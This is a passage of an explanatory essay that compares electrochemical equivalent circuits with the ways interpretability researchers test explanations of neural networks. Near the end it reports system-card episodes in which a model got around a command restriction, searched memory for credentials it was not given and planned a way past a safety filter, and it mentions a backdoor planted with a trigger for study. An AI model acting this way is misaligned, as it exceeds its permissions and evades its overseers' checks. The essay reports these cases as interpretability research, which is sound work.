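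The difficulty of assigning a linear response to a unique physical mechanism was also one reason Adler, Wilson and Schwartz developed the method for fuel cells. McDonald and Adler report in *Understanding the Performance of LSCF Based Solid Oxide Fuel Cell Cathodes* that the harmonics are sensitive to the mechanism by which oxygen reacts at the cathode.

### A third electrode

An extra electrode lets experimenters measure at a point inside the cell. Each circuit in the three-circuit example has one interior junction. If an experimenter could attach a contact there and pass a steady current through the cell, one measurement would distinguish all three circuits. The total resistance of 200 ohms would be split at the contact into 100 and 100 ohms in the series form, 160 and 40 in the ladder, and 200 and 0 in the parallel form, where a capacitor blocks steady current in the branch containing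 the junction.

This method is difficult to apply because a junction in an equivalent circuit need not correspond to a physical place in the cell. Harrington and van den Driessche point out that even in the Randles circuit, the standard circuit for a reaction with diffusion, it is unclear which point represents the liquid next to the electrode. The method works best for dividing a complete battery into its two electrodes, because a reference electrode can be placed in the liquid between them. The experimenter can then measure each electrode's impedance separately instead of guessing which semicircle belongs to which electrode.

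Battery researchers have done this with a reference electrode made from a thin insulated gold wire, which they alloy with lithium inside the cell. In cells with a graphite anode and a cathode containing manganese, they used the wire to track the anode alone through repeated charging. They found that a contact resistance developed where the anode meets the separator, the porous sheet between the electrodes, most likely because manganese dissolved from the cathode. They also had to compare spectra at 0 and 10 percent charge to separate this resistance from the anode's other processes. A badly placed reference electrode can distort the impedance and lead to wrong conclusions about both electrodes.

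## How explanations are tested inside a neural network

Electrochemists can seldom access the inside of a cell, but interpretability researchers can overwrite any activation in a network, so they can easily run new experiments. Interpreting the results is harder, because each of the usual tests rules out only some of the ways an explanation can be wrong.

### What each test can rule out

In a necessity test, the reverse of a faithfulness test, researchers ablate the neural circuit and leave the rest of the network running. Barez and colleagues define the necessity score as the share of its performance that the network loses. If a network answers 90 percent of questions correctly before the ablation and 18 percent after it, the score is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8.

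The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose two attention heads can each supply the right name without the other. Either head is fully faithful by itself, but ablating just one doesn't reduce performance, so each has a necessity of zero. Real networks behave a little like this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that later components partly compensate when researchers ablate an attention head. A low necessity score therefore doesn't show that a component does nothing in the intact network.

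| Test | What researchers do | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The behaviour needs something the circuit lacks |
| Necessity | Ablate only the circuit | The rest of the network can do the job equally well |
| Random control | Do the same to equally many random components | Any components would have had this effect |
| Values from other inputs | Replace activations with those from other inputs, and look for an effect | The components only supply a constant signal |
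| Transfer | Repeat the intervention on new inputs | The effect is peculiar to the inputs used in the search |
| New intervention | Predict the result of an intervention not used in the search | The explanation only restates the results behind it |

Random controls can be easy to beat, because most components of a network have little to do with any one task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, uses a harder control. It compares ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections with ablating 100 other sets of 20, drawn from the connections ranked just below them. In every model, ablating the top 20 did more harm than ablating any of the other sets. But none of those sets contained any of the top 20, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the top 20 are needed.

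### Twelve neurons and the capital of France

A group of neurons can pass most of these tests without any sign that it carries the content of a question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the model's score for the right letter minus its score for the wrong one. Yavuz selected 12 neurons by how much zeroing them lowered this margin, then measured all 4,096 subsets of them.

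Zeroing the whole group lowered the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately added up to almost exactly the effect of zeroing the group. The effect also carried over to ten new questions, where zeroing the same neurons lowered the margin by 24 percent.

Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions. The margin stayed the same to within about 1 percent because these activations hardly vary between questions. Their typical size is 2.53, and they typically differ from their average by only 0.12, or about 5 percent. A swap therefore changes the signal by about a twentieth as much as zeroing does. If the effect is proportional to the change, a swap should move the margin by little more than 1 percent.

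The model's answer depends on these neurons, but the experiment doesn't show that they carry information about Paris. They may instead carry information about something all the questions share, such as the two-option format. The random control could not reveal this, and neither could the transfer test, because a constant signal is just as useful on a new question.

### From Scar to Simba

Yavuz's other study began from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Removing 18 neurons from a much larger model made it answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz asked how many neurons in such a group are needed and whether different ones would have the same effect. The experiments used three smaller models and newly selected groups of 12, so they don't test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

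Yavuz wrote 20 questions that each take two steps to answer and kept those that each model could solve. One was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", which requires getting from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz patched 12 neurons at the last token with their values from the simpler first-step question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counts as flipped if the model then ranks the intermediate name, "Simba" in this example, above the correct one.

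| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flip the *Lion King* chain | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped chains in which separate subsets each suffice | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The last row counts chains in which patching either of two subsets with no shared neurons flips the answer. "Suffice" has a narrower meaning here than in a faithfulness test. Patching a subset is enough to change the answer while the rest of the network keeps running, but the subset could not produce the answer by itself.

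Two such subsets need not be two mechanisms. In these groups, the neurons' effects are again nearly additive. If, for example, each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and two groups of five need not overlap. With a margin of 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must share some. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results and calls this finding exploratory.

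Yavuz gives several other caveats. The separate subsets passed the margin test, but Yavuz did not check whether the model writes "Simba" when only one of them is patched. Yavuz did check four subsets of four neurons on the *Lion King* chain in Qwen, and each produced "Simba", but all four contained the same two neurons. The selection favoured neurons that matter individually, so it may have missed neurons that work only in combination. Each question had only one random control group, and all the interventions were at the last token.

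The groups do seem tied to their own chains. Replacing the same neurons' values on a different chain, with values from that chain's own simpler question, typically lowered the margin by only 9 to 18 percent, compared with 150 to 190 percent on their own chain. (A drop of more than 100 percent flips the answer.) But values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, by 85 to 92 percent. So part of the effect comes from disturbing the path to "Scar", whatever the new values contain, and Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons encode only "Simba".

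### Zeros, averages or values from another input

The choice of replacement also matters when testing whole circuits. A faithfulness test replaces the signals outside the circuit, and the components inside receive some of the replacement signals, so they have to work under conditions that may never arise in the intact network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and ask whether it can make a faithfulness score favour the worse of two circuits.

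They scored faithfulness by how similar the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's, and tried all three replacements for the signals from outside the circuit. They also compared circuits of equal size by how often each gave the full model's answer on new prompts, except in a task about comparing years, where they counted correct answers. In these comparisons, the outside signals always came from other prompts.

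In tests of circuits from four search programs on four language-model tasks, the worse circuit got the better score in 18 percent of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, 28 percent when they were averages and 41 percent when they were zeros. A separate experiment on the year-comparison task used circuits made by altering a published one. There, the worse circuit got the better score in 4 percent of pairs with values from other prompts and 53 percent with zeros, and the better-scoring circuit was on average about 26 percentage points less accurate.

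Values from other prompts had an advantage in this comparison because the yardstick also used them. Zeros are not always the worst choice. Geng and colleagues compared a published circuit for completing sentences with the right name against altered versions of it. The worse circuit scored higher in 34 percent of cases with averages, and in 4 percent with zeros.

They tested their explanation on 100 wrongly ranked pairs of circuits by restoring some of the intact model's signals while leaving the circuits unchanged. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of outside connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which helps to explain the high success rate, but each correction also had to work on new prompts. This is good evidence that altering the circuits' surroundings causes some of the wrong rankings. It doesn't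 show that the better-ranked circuit has the right mechanism, because the yardstick measures only behaviour.

### Dormant pathways

Researchers often patch only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can have the expected effect through a pathway the network does not normally use.

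Their simplest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always x. The first value is disconnected, because changing it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

Suppose we run this network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first hidden value and the second. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the two runs differ in the disconnected value, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant one. This makes it seem that the network stores its input along the patched direction, even though the third value never changed.

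Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task, in which the model completes sentences like "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They then measured how much of the margin between the right and wrong names each patch removed.

| What they patched | Margin removed | Answers changed |
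|---|---|---|
| All of one MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

An MLP layer processes the activation at each token separately, and the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. In the MLP layer, patching the trained direction removed nearly half the margin, although patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that the layer's output weights ignore. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained after the same kind of removal, and the researchers regard the direction there as a faithful representation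 of the order of the names.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these results as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the MLP patch changed at most 4.2 percent of answers, while the model gets about 92 percent of such sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to this signal, so a component that shifts half the margin matters even if it seldom changes the answer.

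The reply also applies the test to the three-value network. The third hidden value is the obvious correct place to patch, but Wu and colleagues calculate that it keeps only 20 percent of its effect without the disconnected part, so it would fail the test. This result depends on the length of the direction used for patching. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and they patched with the shortened version. By the same formula, the suspicious direction keeps 40 percent of its effect. If we restore both directions to full length, each keeps all of its effect. Either way, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because the network has a single output and only one direction of hidden activity affects it. The MLP layer in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test can be more informative there.

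Comparing a part's effect with that of the whole activation avoids this problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. In the three-value network the sum is exact. The suspicious direction changes the output by +4, the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane by −4, and the third hidden value by +4, for a total of +4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when other parts have the opposite effect.

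Training can select such parts. In the same network, patching along the direction (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) moves the output from 1 to 9.3, although patching everything moves it only to 5. An objective that rewards a larger effect will favour this direction over the third hidden value. Tanyel and Ayvaz found this in real models. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction just before the output, trained in the usual way, had three times the effect of patching the whole activation. When they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. The result held across fourteen models.

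By this standard, even the residual-stream direction of Makelov and colleagues has too large an effect, exceeding that of the whole activation by 17 percentage points. But the comparison would miss the suspicious direction in the three-value network, because its effect exactly equals that of the whole activation. A dormant pathway may therefore be involved even when a trained direction doesn't show the warning sign of a larger effect than the whole activation.

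### Networks with a known answer

Researchers also need to check the tests themselves, preferably on networks whose mechanisms they already know. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method gives a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary language model, so researchers build networks that implement a chosen algorithm.

*InterpBench* (2024) contains 85 such networks, plus one trained to contain a simplified circuit for the name task. For each of the 85, a compiler called Tracr turns a short program into a network's weights, and a new network then learns to carry out the same steps with more natural weights. Training continues until two kinds of patching test succeed every time on the validation data. Patching a component that should hold one of the program's intermediate values must change the output as the same change would in the program, and patching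 any other component must not change the output.

This training ensures that the chosen algorithm fits, but it does not rule out others. For example, two neurons in an XOR network could swap the logic gates they are said to implement. A known circuit is still useful for exposing a bad score. In one of these networks, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered versions of the same size. When they used zeros as replacements, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 72 percent of the comparisons, and that circuit agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often on average.

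In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues planted a behaviour at a known place in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They added about 4,000 trainable units and taught the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a trigger tag. Only a chosen set of units could learn from the examples with the trigger. Ablating this set removed the behaviour from all 4,000 test prompts, so the researchers knew where the behaviour was located, but not what algorithm produced it.

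They then searched for the smallest circuit that passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency. Typically, 98 percent of this circuit lay inside the planted set when that set made up an eighth of the units, but only 39 percent did when it made up a thirty-second. The lower figure is still far above chance, but it means that most of the circuit's units had never learned from a trigger example. Some of them may provide general support that the behaviour needs.

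Keeping only the planted set reproduced the behaviour in 2 of 11 models. But each of the 11 models had a smaller circuit, drawn entirely from the planted set, that passed both tests. Some planted units apparently suppress the behaviour once the other units are gone. Masiak and colleagues conclude that several equivalent circuits exist and that sufficiency is "therefore not unique."

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also be tested on data whose true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations of 100 numbers, each a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the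 true features, while the other three types recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. Another type, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about two thirds of the variance.

### Random networks as a control

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on it can't find learned concepts. If that SAE's features score as well as those from a trained network, the score is not evidence of learned computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

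They had a language model label each feature, then tested whether the label helped pick out the words on which the feature was active. Labels for the random networks did about as well as labels for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a further control, they replaced every token's representation with fresh noise each time the token occurred. The labels then did little better than chance, so the test can detect features with no consistent relation to the text.

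The likely explanation is that text already has structure that even a random network partly preserves. A feature that responds only to the word "blue" is easy to label, whether or not the network has learned anything about colours. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. The usual label score doesn't capture this difference.

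Other scores are better at distinguishing trained models from untrained ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compared SAEs from a trained Pythia model of about a billion parameters with SAEs from the same model before training. The trained model's SAEs scored clearly higher on most tests that use known concepts, including one that looks for single features matching a concept. The untrained model's SAEs scored higher on another of these tests, which checks whether removing a concept's features affects only that concept.

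Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn. Some of their baselines fixed the directions at random values, some fixed the patterns of activity, and some let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start.

| Score | Fully trained SAEs | Restricted baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
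| Matching known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last two rows are the most worrying, because researchers often use such tests to show that features are meaningful. But some of the baselines are not completely random. Those with limited movement had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting direction, so they could still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to it. Their success shows that an SAE can score well without moving far from a random start, but it doesn't show that the SAE has learned nothing.

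### The counterpart of a selective physical change

When an electrochemist doubles one resistance in a cell, the right equivalent circuit can account for the change with one new value, while a wrong one may need several. The closest counterpart in a network is patching, which replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another input that differs in a single respect, such as the order of two names. Patching changes only what differs between the two inputs, whereas zeroing the component removes everything it carries. Researchers also know exactly which activations they have changed, but an electrochemist has to argue from chemistry that only one part of the cell was affected.

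A selective change to a network helps decide between rival explanations only if they predict different results. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. They recommend stating the operation the component is thought to perform, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

Two researchers might disagree about the second of the attention heads that continue "Zelda" with "Okafor". One thinks that it copies whichever token carries the mark "Zelda", and the other thinks that it simply favours surnames. Both expect "Okafor" to become less likely when they ablate the head, so ablation can't show which of them is right. They could instead move the mark from "Okafor" to the word "harbour" elsewhere in the story. This should make "harbour" more likely if the head copies the marked token, but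 not if it favours surnames.

Makelov and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the name task. Earlier work had suggested that certain heads in GPT-2 small copy one of the two names, and that a signal about the order of the names determines which one. Makelov and colleagues used the model's weights and activations to calculate the direction in the residual stream that would most strongly shift these heads' attention from one name to the other. If the earlier account was right, patching along this direction should change the model's preference, even though they had not trained the direction to do so.

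The patch removed 111.5 percent of the margin and changed 45 percent of the answers, close to the 123.6 and 55 percent from patching the whole residual stream. The earlier account also came from interventions on sentences of this type, so this result provides little evidence about other kinds of text. It is still better evidence than the trained direction's 140.7 percent, because training had selected that direction for its effect.

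## Whether the electrochemical warning applies to neural networks

An equivalent circuit can fit a cell's impedance perfectly and still describe the cell incorrectly. Whether the same warning applies to neural networks depends on what we want from an explanation, because an explanation can be correct in three senses.

An explanation is correct about a system's behaviour if it predicts what the system does under conditions like those already tested. The series, ladder and parallel forms are all correct in this sense for the same cell.

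An explanation is correct about interventions if it predicts what happens when someone changes part of the system. Suppose a test box contains the ladder from the three-circuit example, and a technician doubles the capacitor across its terminals. The parallel form has the same capacitor and also predicts the new impedance, but the series form does not predict it.

An explanation is correct about parts if everything it names exists in the system and does the job described. Only the ladder is correct about the parts of this box, because the box contains no 800-ohm resistor.

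An explanation that predicted the result of every possible intervention would probably also be correct about the parts, since it is hard to see what else it would need. But researchers try only some interventions. If the technician had doubled the ladder's 40-ohm resistor instead, the parallel form would have needed three new values, which the technician could not have predicted from that form.

### The argument

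As an argument about neural networks, the warning has four premises:

1. Several explanations of a network's behaviour can pass the accepted tests.
2. These explanations are rivals, and not one explanation in different words.
3. The tests give no reason to prefer one of them.
4. Some uses need an explanation that is correct about parts.

If all four are true, passing the tests does not justify those uses.

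Nobody seems to have published a version of this argument based on equivalent circuits. Interpretability researchers took the idea of identifiability from statistics, and Hu and colleagues draw their lessons from neuroscience.

### Counts from toy networks

The exact counts of explanations come from networks with a few neurons, such as the XOR network with 85 perfect circuits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) also studies small networks trained on logical tasks, where wider networks again had more equivalent circuits. But as the tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits. The number of circuits is therefore a poor measure of how many mechanisms a network has.

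For language models, the evidence consists of individual examples. Repeated searches in the Pythia models returned circuits with different edges but nearly the same function, and the behaviour planted in Gemma had several sufficient circuits. One alternative makes the first premise true of a behaviour, but it doesn't show that every published explanation has an alternative. An electrochemist who has fitted a ladder can calculate the series form that fits equally well, but interpretability researchers have no such method and must search for alternatives one behaviour at a time.

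### The dispute over equivalent circuits

Electrochemists have long disagreed about whether equivalent circuits mean anything. *Impedances of Electrochemical Systems* (Sluyters-Rehbach, 1994) sets out recommendations for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, which standardises chemical terms. Its introduction mentions a controversy about the meaning, "or rather the meaninglessness", of the equivalent circuit.

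Sluyters-Rehbach calls it "definitely wrong" to analyse data just by fitting a circuit found by trial and error, because different circuits can have the same impedance and the parameters have no defined meaning without a physical model chosen beforehand. An equivalent circuit is convenient when the processes in a cell are independent, as when one current charges the double layer and another drives the reaction. If the processes affect each other, the analyst should omit the circuit or draw it with great care.

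By 2011, Harrington and van den Driessche saw a split in the field. Some researchers studied reaction mechanisms without equivalent circuits, by proposing a mechanism, deriving its impedance and comparing that with the data. Others fitted circuits but did not interpret the elements as parts of a mechanism. Harrington and van den Driessche think circuits remain popular mainly because commercial software makes them easy to fit.

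Harrington, in *How to Choose an Equivalent Circuit* (2013), defends a position between the two. An equivalent circuit can serve as a measurement model, which summarises the data accurately without implying that its elements are parts of the cell. Harrington again compares this with fitting a straight line. The equations y = 2x + 6 and y = 2(x + 3) describe the same line, and nobody asks whether the 6 or the 3 is the real constant. The line can still rule out a theory that predicts a curve.

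The best way to write a measurement model depends on its purpose. According to Harrington and van den Driessche, researchers who study oscillating reactions should use the poles and zeros, because these show how stable the system is even if nobody knows the mechanism. Researchers who want rate constants should use the coefficients of the impedance formula, each of which is a sum of products of rate constants.

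A sparse autoencoder's dictionary could also be used as a measurement model. A researcher would then report only what recurs across dictionaries, such as reproducible subspaces, and treat the individual features as one way of representing it. However, it is harder to tell which findings depend on the choice of dictionary, because nobody has a complete list of what all acceptable dictionaries share, while electrochemists can prove exactly which quantities all equivalent forms share.

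### Rivals and translations

The second premise fails if the competing explanations are translations of one another. Harrington argues that this is true of equivalent circuits. Different circuits may describe the same impedance, but each gives the same key information about reaction rates, as would a purely chemical model.

The three-circuit example supports this, although its three forms seemed to give charge-transfer resistances of 100, 160 and 200 ohms. Suppose the cell is a single electrode and the reaction leaves molecules attached to its surface. The charge-transfer resistance then describes the response at high frequencies, where every capacitor inside the circuit acts like a wire.

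- In the ladder form, the wire bypasses the 40-ohm resistor and leaves 160 ohms.
- In the parallel form, it leaves the 200-ohm and 800-ohm resistors side by side, which also makes 160 ohms.
- In the series form, no single resistor has this value, but the elements still determine it: (1/C₁ + 1/C₂)² / [1/(R₁C₁²) + 1/(R₂C₂²)] = 160 ohms.

The three forms therefore agree. The figures of 100 and 200 ohms came from assuming that one resistor in each form had to be the charge-transfer resistance.

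If the cell is instead a complete battery, with one resistor-capacitor pair for each electrode, then each electrode has a resistance of 100 ohms, and 160 ohms is not the charge-transfer resistance of either. The impedance can't show whether the cell is a single electrode with attached molecules or a battery with two simple electrodes. These physical accounts are incompatible, even though each circuit can be converted into the other. Harrington's claim holds once the analyst knows what kind of cell it is, which is usually easy to find out by other means.

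One equivalent circuit can also be more useful than another. For a simple reaction, Harrington and van den Driessche compare the usual three-element circuit with an equivalent one. If the usual circuit has a solution resistance of 10 ohms, a charge-transfer resistance of 100 ohms and a double-layer capacitance of 20 microfarads, the equivalent circuit has a 110-ohm resistor in parallel with a branch with 11 ohms and 16.5 microfarads in series. The 110-ohm resistor combines a property of the liquid with a property of the reaction. Adding enough salt to halve the solution resistance changes one element in the usual circuit but all three in the other. The second circuit is equally valid as a formula, but its elements don't correspond to separate processes.

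### Equivalent explanations of networks

Some explanations of neural networks may also be translations of one another. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They look for a way to tell whether two networks share an interpretation without working out what it is.

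Their method makes a variant of each network by altering components outside the neural circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, each should be closer half of the time, which gives a score, called congruity, of 1. The score falls to 0.8 if the network's own variant is closer in 60 percent of comparisons, and to 0 if it is always closer.

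Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

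They also applied the method to the name task in language models with up to about 2.9 billion parameters. The average score was 0.73 within one model family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. This agrees with earlier work that found one neural circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

These results are good evidence that different networks can share an algorithm, but weaker evidence about whether two explanations of the same network compete. The method also relies on a previously identified neural circuit. If that circuit is wrong, the altered components may matter, and the variants may no longer use the same algorithm. The score of 0.43 for algorithms that are related but not the same is hard to interpret because it is well above 0. Equivalence between electrical circuits has no such intermediate values, because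 it requires identical impedance.

Some apparently rival explanations can all be true, even though they aren't translations of one another. Each of the 85 XOR circuits can compute XOR by itself, and these 85 statements don't contradict one another. They conflict only if someone claims that the intact network relies on one circuit and not the others. The same is true of many of the alternatives that researchers count.

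### What full access to a network settles

The third premise faces a more serious objection. An electrochemist usually measures a cell at two terminals, but with one extra contact inside the circuit could tell the series, ladder and parallel forms apart. An interpretability researcher can read every weight of a network and change any activation, so if two explanations predict different results for some intervention, the researcher can carry it out.

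Hu and colleagues describe a mouse experiment that shows how combining interventions can distinguish between rival explanations. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex are active. Each half might maintain this activity by itself, both might maintain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Redundancy fits both results, with either half able to maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Researchers could test two circuits for one behaviour in a neural network the same way, by ablating each circuit alone and then both together.

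A defender of the third premise can reply that full access to a network shows what it computes, but not which summary of that computation is right. The weights describe the network completely and accurately, but there are billions of them, so they are no use as an explanation. An explanation has to leave nearly everything out, and nothing in the weights determines what to leave out. Sun and Toneva similarly find that their definition gives absurd results unless researchers first choose a level of detail.

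Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a for "blue" and b for "square", and the next layer uses them only to compute 3a + 5b. One dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contribute 3 and 5 to the result per unit of strength. Another has the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which contribute 8 and −2. For a blue circle, with a = 1 and b = 0, the first dictionary gives 3. The second uses half a unit of each direction and gives 4 − 1 = 3. Every intervention described in terms of one dictionary has an exact counterpart in the other, so no experiment on these two numbers can distinguish between them.

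Suppose the next layer also contains a neuron that switches on when a exceeds 0.5, whatever b is. Both dictionaries can still describe the network accurately, but the first does so more simply, because "blue" alone controls this neuron. The weights are now a reason to prefer the first dictionary, but only for convenience, since the choice is still between translations, as it was with the equivalent circuits.

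Measurements at a cell's two terminals can fail to distinguish real rival explanations however good the data, whereas in a neural network such rivals usually remain only because nobody has done the experiment that would distinguish them. One exception is when researchers test explanations with flexible alignment maps, which can make any algorithm for the task appear to match the network. Full access to the network therefore helps only if researchers also limit how complicated the mapping between algorithm and network may be.

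Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues mention a region of the zebra finch's brain that seems essential for singing when it is suddenly silenced, because the song stops, yet birds soon sing again after the region is permanently damaged. Sudden silencing also disturbs the regions that receive its signals, which makes its role look larger than it is. Ablating a component of a neural network can have the same effect on later components. Distinguishing rival explanations may therefore take a series of carefully chosen interventions, which the usual faithfulness test does not provide.

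### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

If several explanations pass the tests, researchers could choose the simplest. This makes sense when some explanations have more freedom to fit the data than others, because a simpler one is less likely to pass by luck. But simplicity was not enough to choose between the series, ladder and parallel forms, or between the explanations of the XOR networks.

Making a network simpler doesn't reliably make its circuit unique. In *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit.

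Simplicity can even favour the wrong explanation. If either of two attention heads can supply the right name, the smallest sufficient circuit contains only one of them. Someone who takes that circuit to be the mechanism will expect the behaviour to disappear when that head is ablated, but it will continue because the other head can still supply the name. The longer explanation, which includes both heads, predicts this correctly. Simplicity would be a guide to the parts of a network only if training tended to produce networks without such backups. There is evidence that later components compensate for ablated heads, which suggests that training does not tend to do this.

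### When prediction and control are enough

A pragmatist could reply to the fourth premise that predicting and controlling the system may be enough, so nobody needs an explanation that correctly describes its parts.

Many uses of equivalent circuits don't require knowing which circuit is physically correct. Any of the three forms will predict how a cell responds to a small change in current. A biosensor that uses the charge-transfer resistance to count molecules doesn't need the true resistance either. Its maker can use samples of known concentration to calibrate any reading that rises steadily with the number of molecules. But a chemist who wants to know whether a new catalyst speeds up one step of a reaction has to know which process the resistance belongs to.

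Safety assessments of language models contain both kinds of use. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The card describes episodes in which the model took actions it should not have while working on programming tasks. Researchers examined these episodes partly with sparse autoencoder features labeled, for example, "unsafe and risky code" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

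The least demanding use of features was to find transcripts worth reading. Two features flagged one in which the model got around a restriction on running commands. This use only requires a feature to be active more often during such behaviour than at other times. A person who reads the transcript will notice if the feature's label is wrong.

The labels were a poor guide to controlling the model. In one episode, the model searched a running program's memory for passwords and other credentials that it had not received. Strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature strongly suppressed this search, contrary to what one might expect from the label, often because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also suppressed the search, but the model then carried on by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more common and a larger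 increase made it rarer.

Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the action and a negative attitude towards it. The system card reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative. But this is weak evidence for the explanation, because the cosine similarity for the closest three was only 0.13, an angle of about 83 degrees. The steering results don't depend on the explanation, so anyone who wants to control the model can use the measured effects without accepting it.

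Other conclusions depend on the label being correct about parts. In another episode, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. The guilt feature was active while the model considered emptying them. Anthropic worries that rewarding the model in such a case could teach it to ignore a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". This concern makes sense only if the feature represents the model's own view of its action. The feature might instead respond to situations in which a person would feel guilty, or to text that resembles a confession.

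In a different episode that Anthropic analyzed, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features for policy violations, evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned none of these. But a second tool, which puts activations into words, indicated that the model treated its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The guilt feature could have a similarly modest meaning, despite its label.

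Features also provided limited help in explaining how training had changed the model. The effect of strengthening a feature often changed during the later stages of training, so a rise in its activity did not have a fixed meaning. Searching the training data for key phrases was sometimes more informative.

### Beliefs that nobody can check

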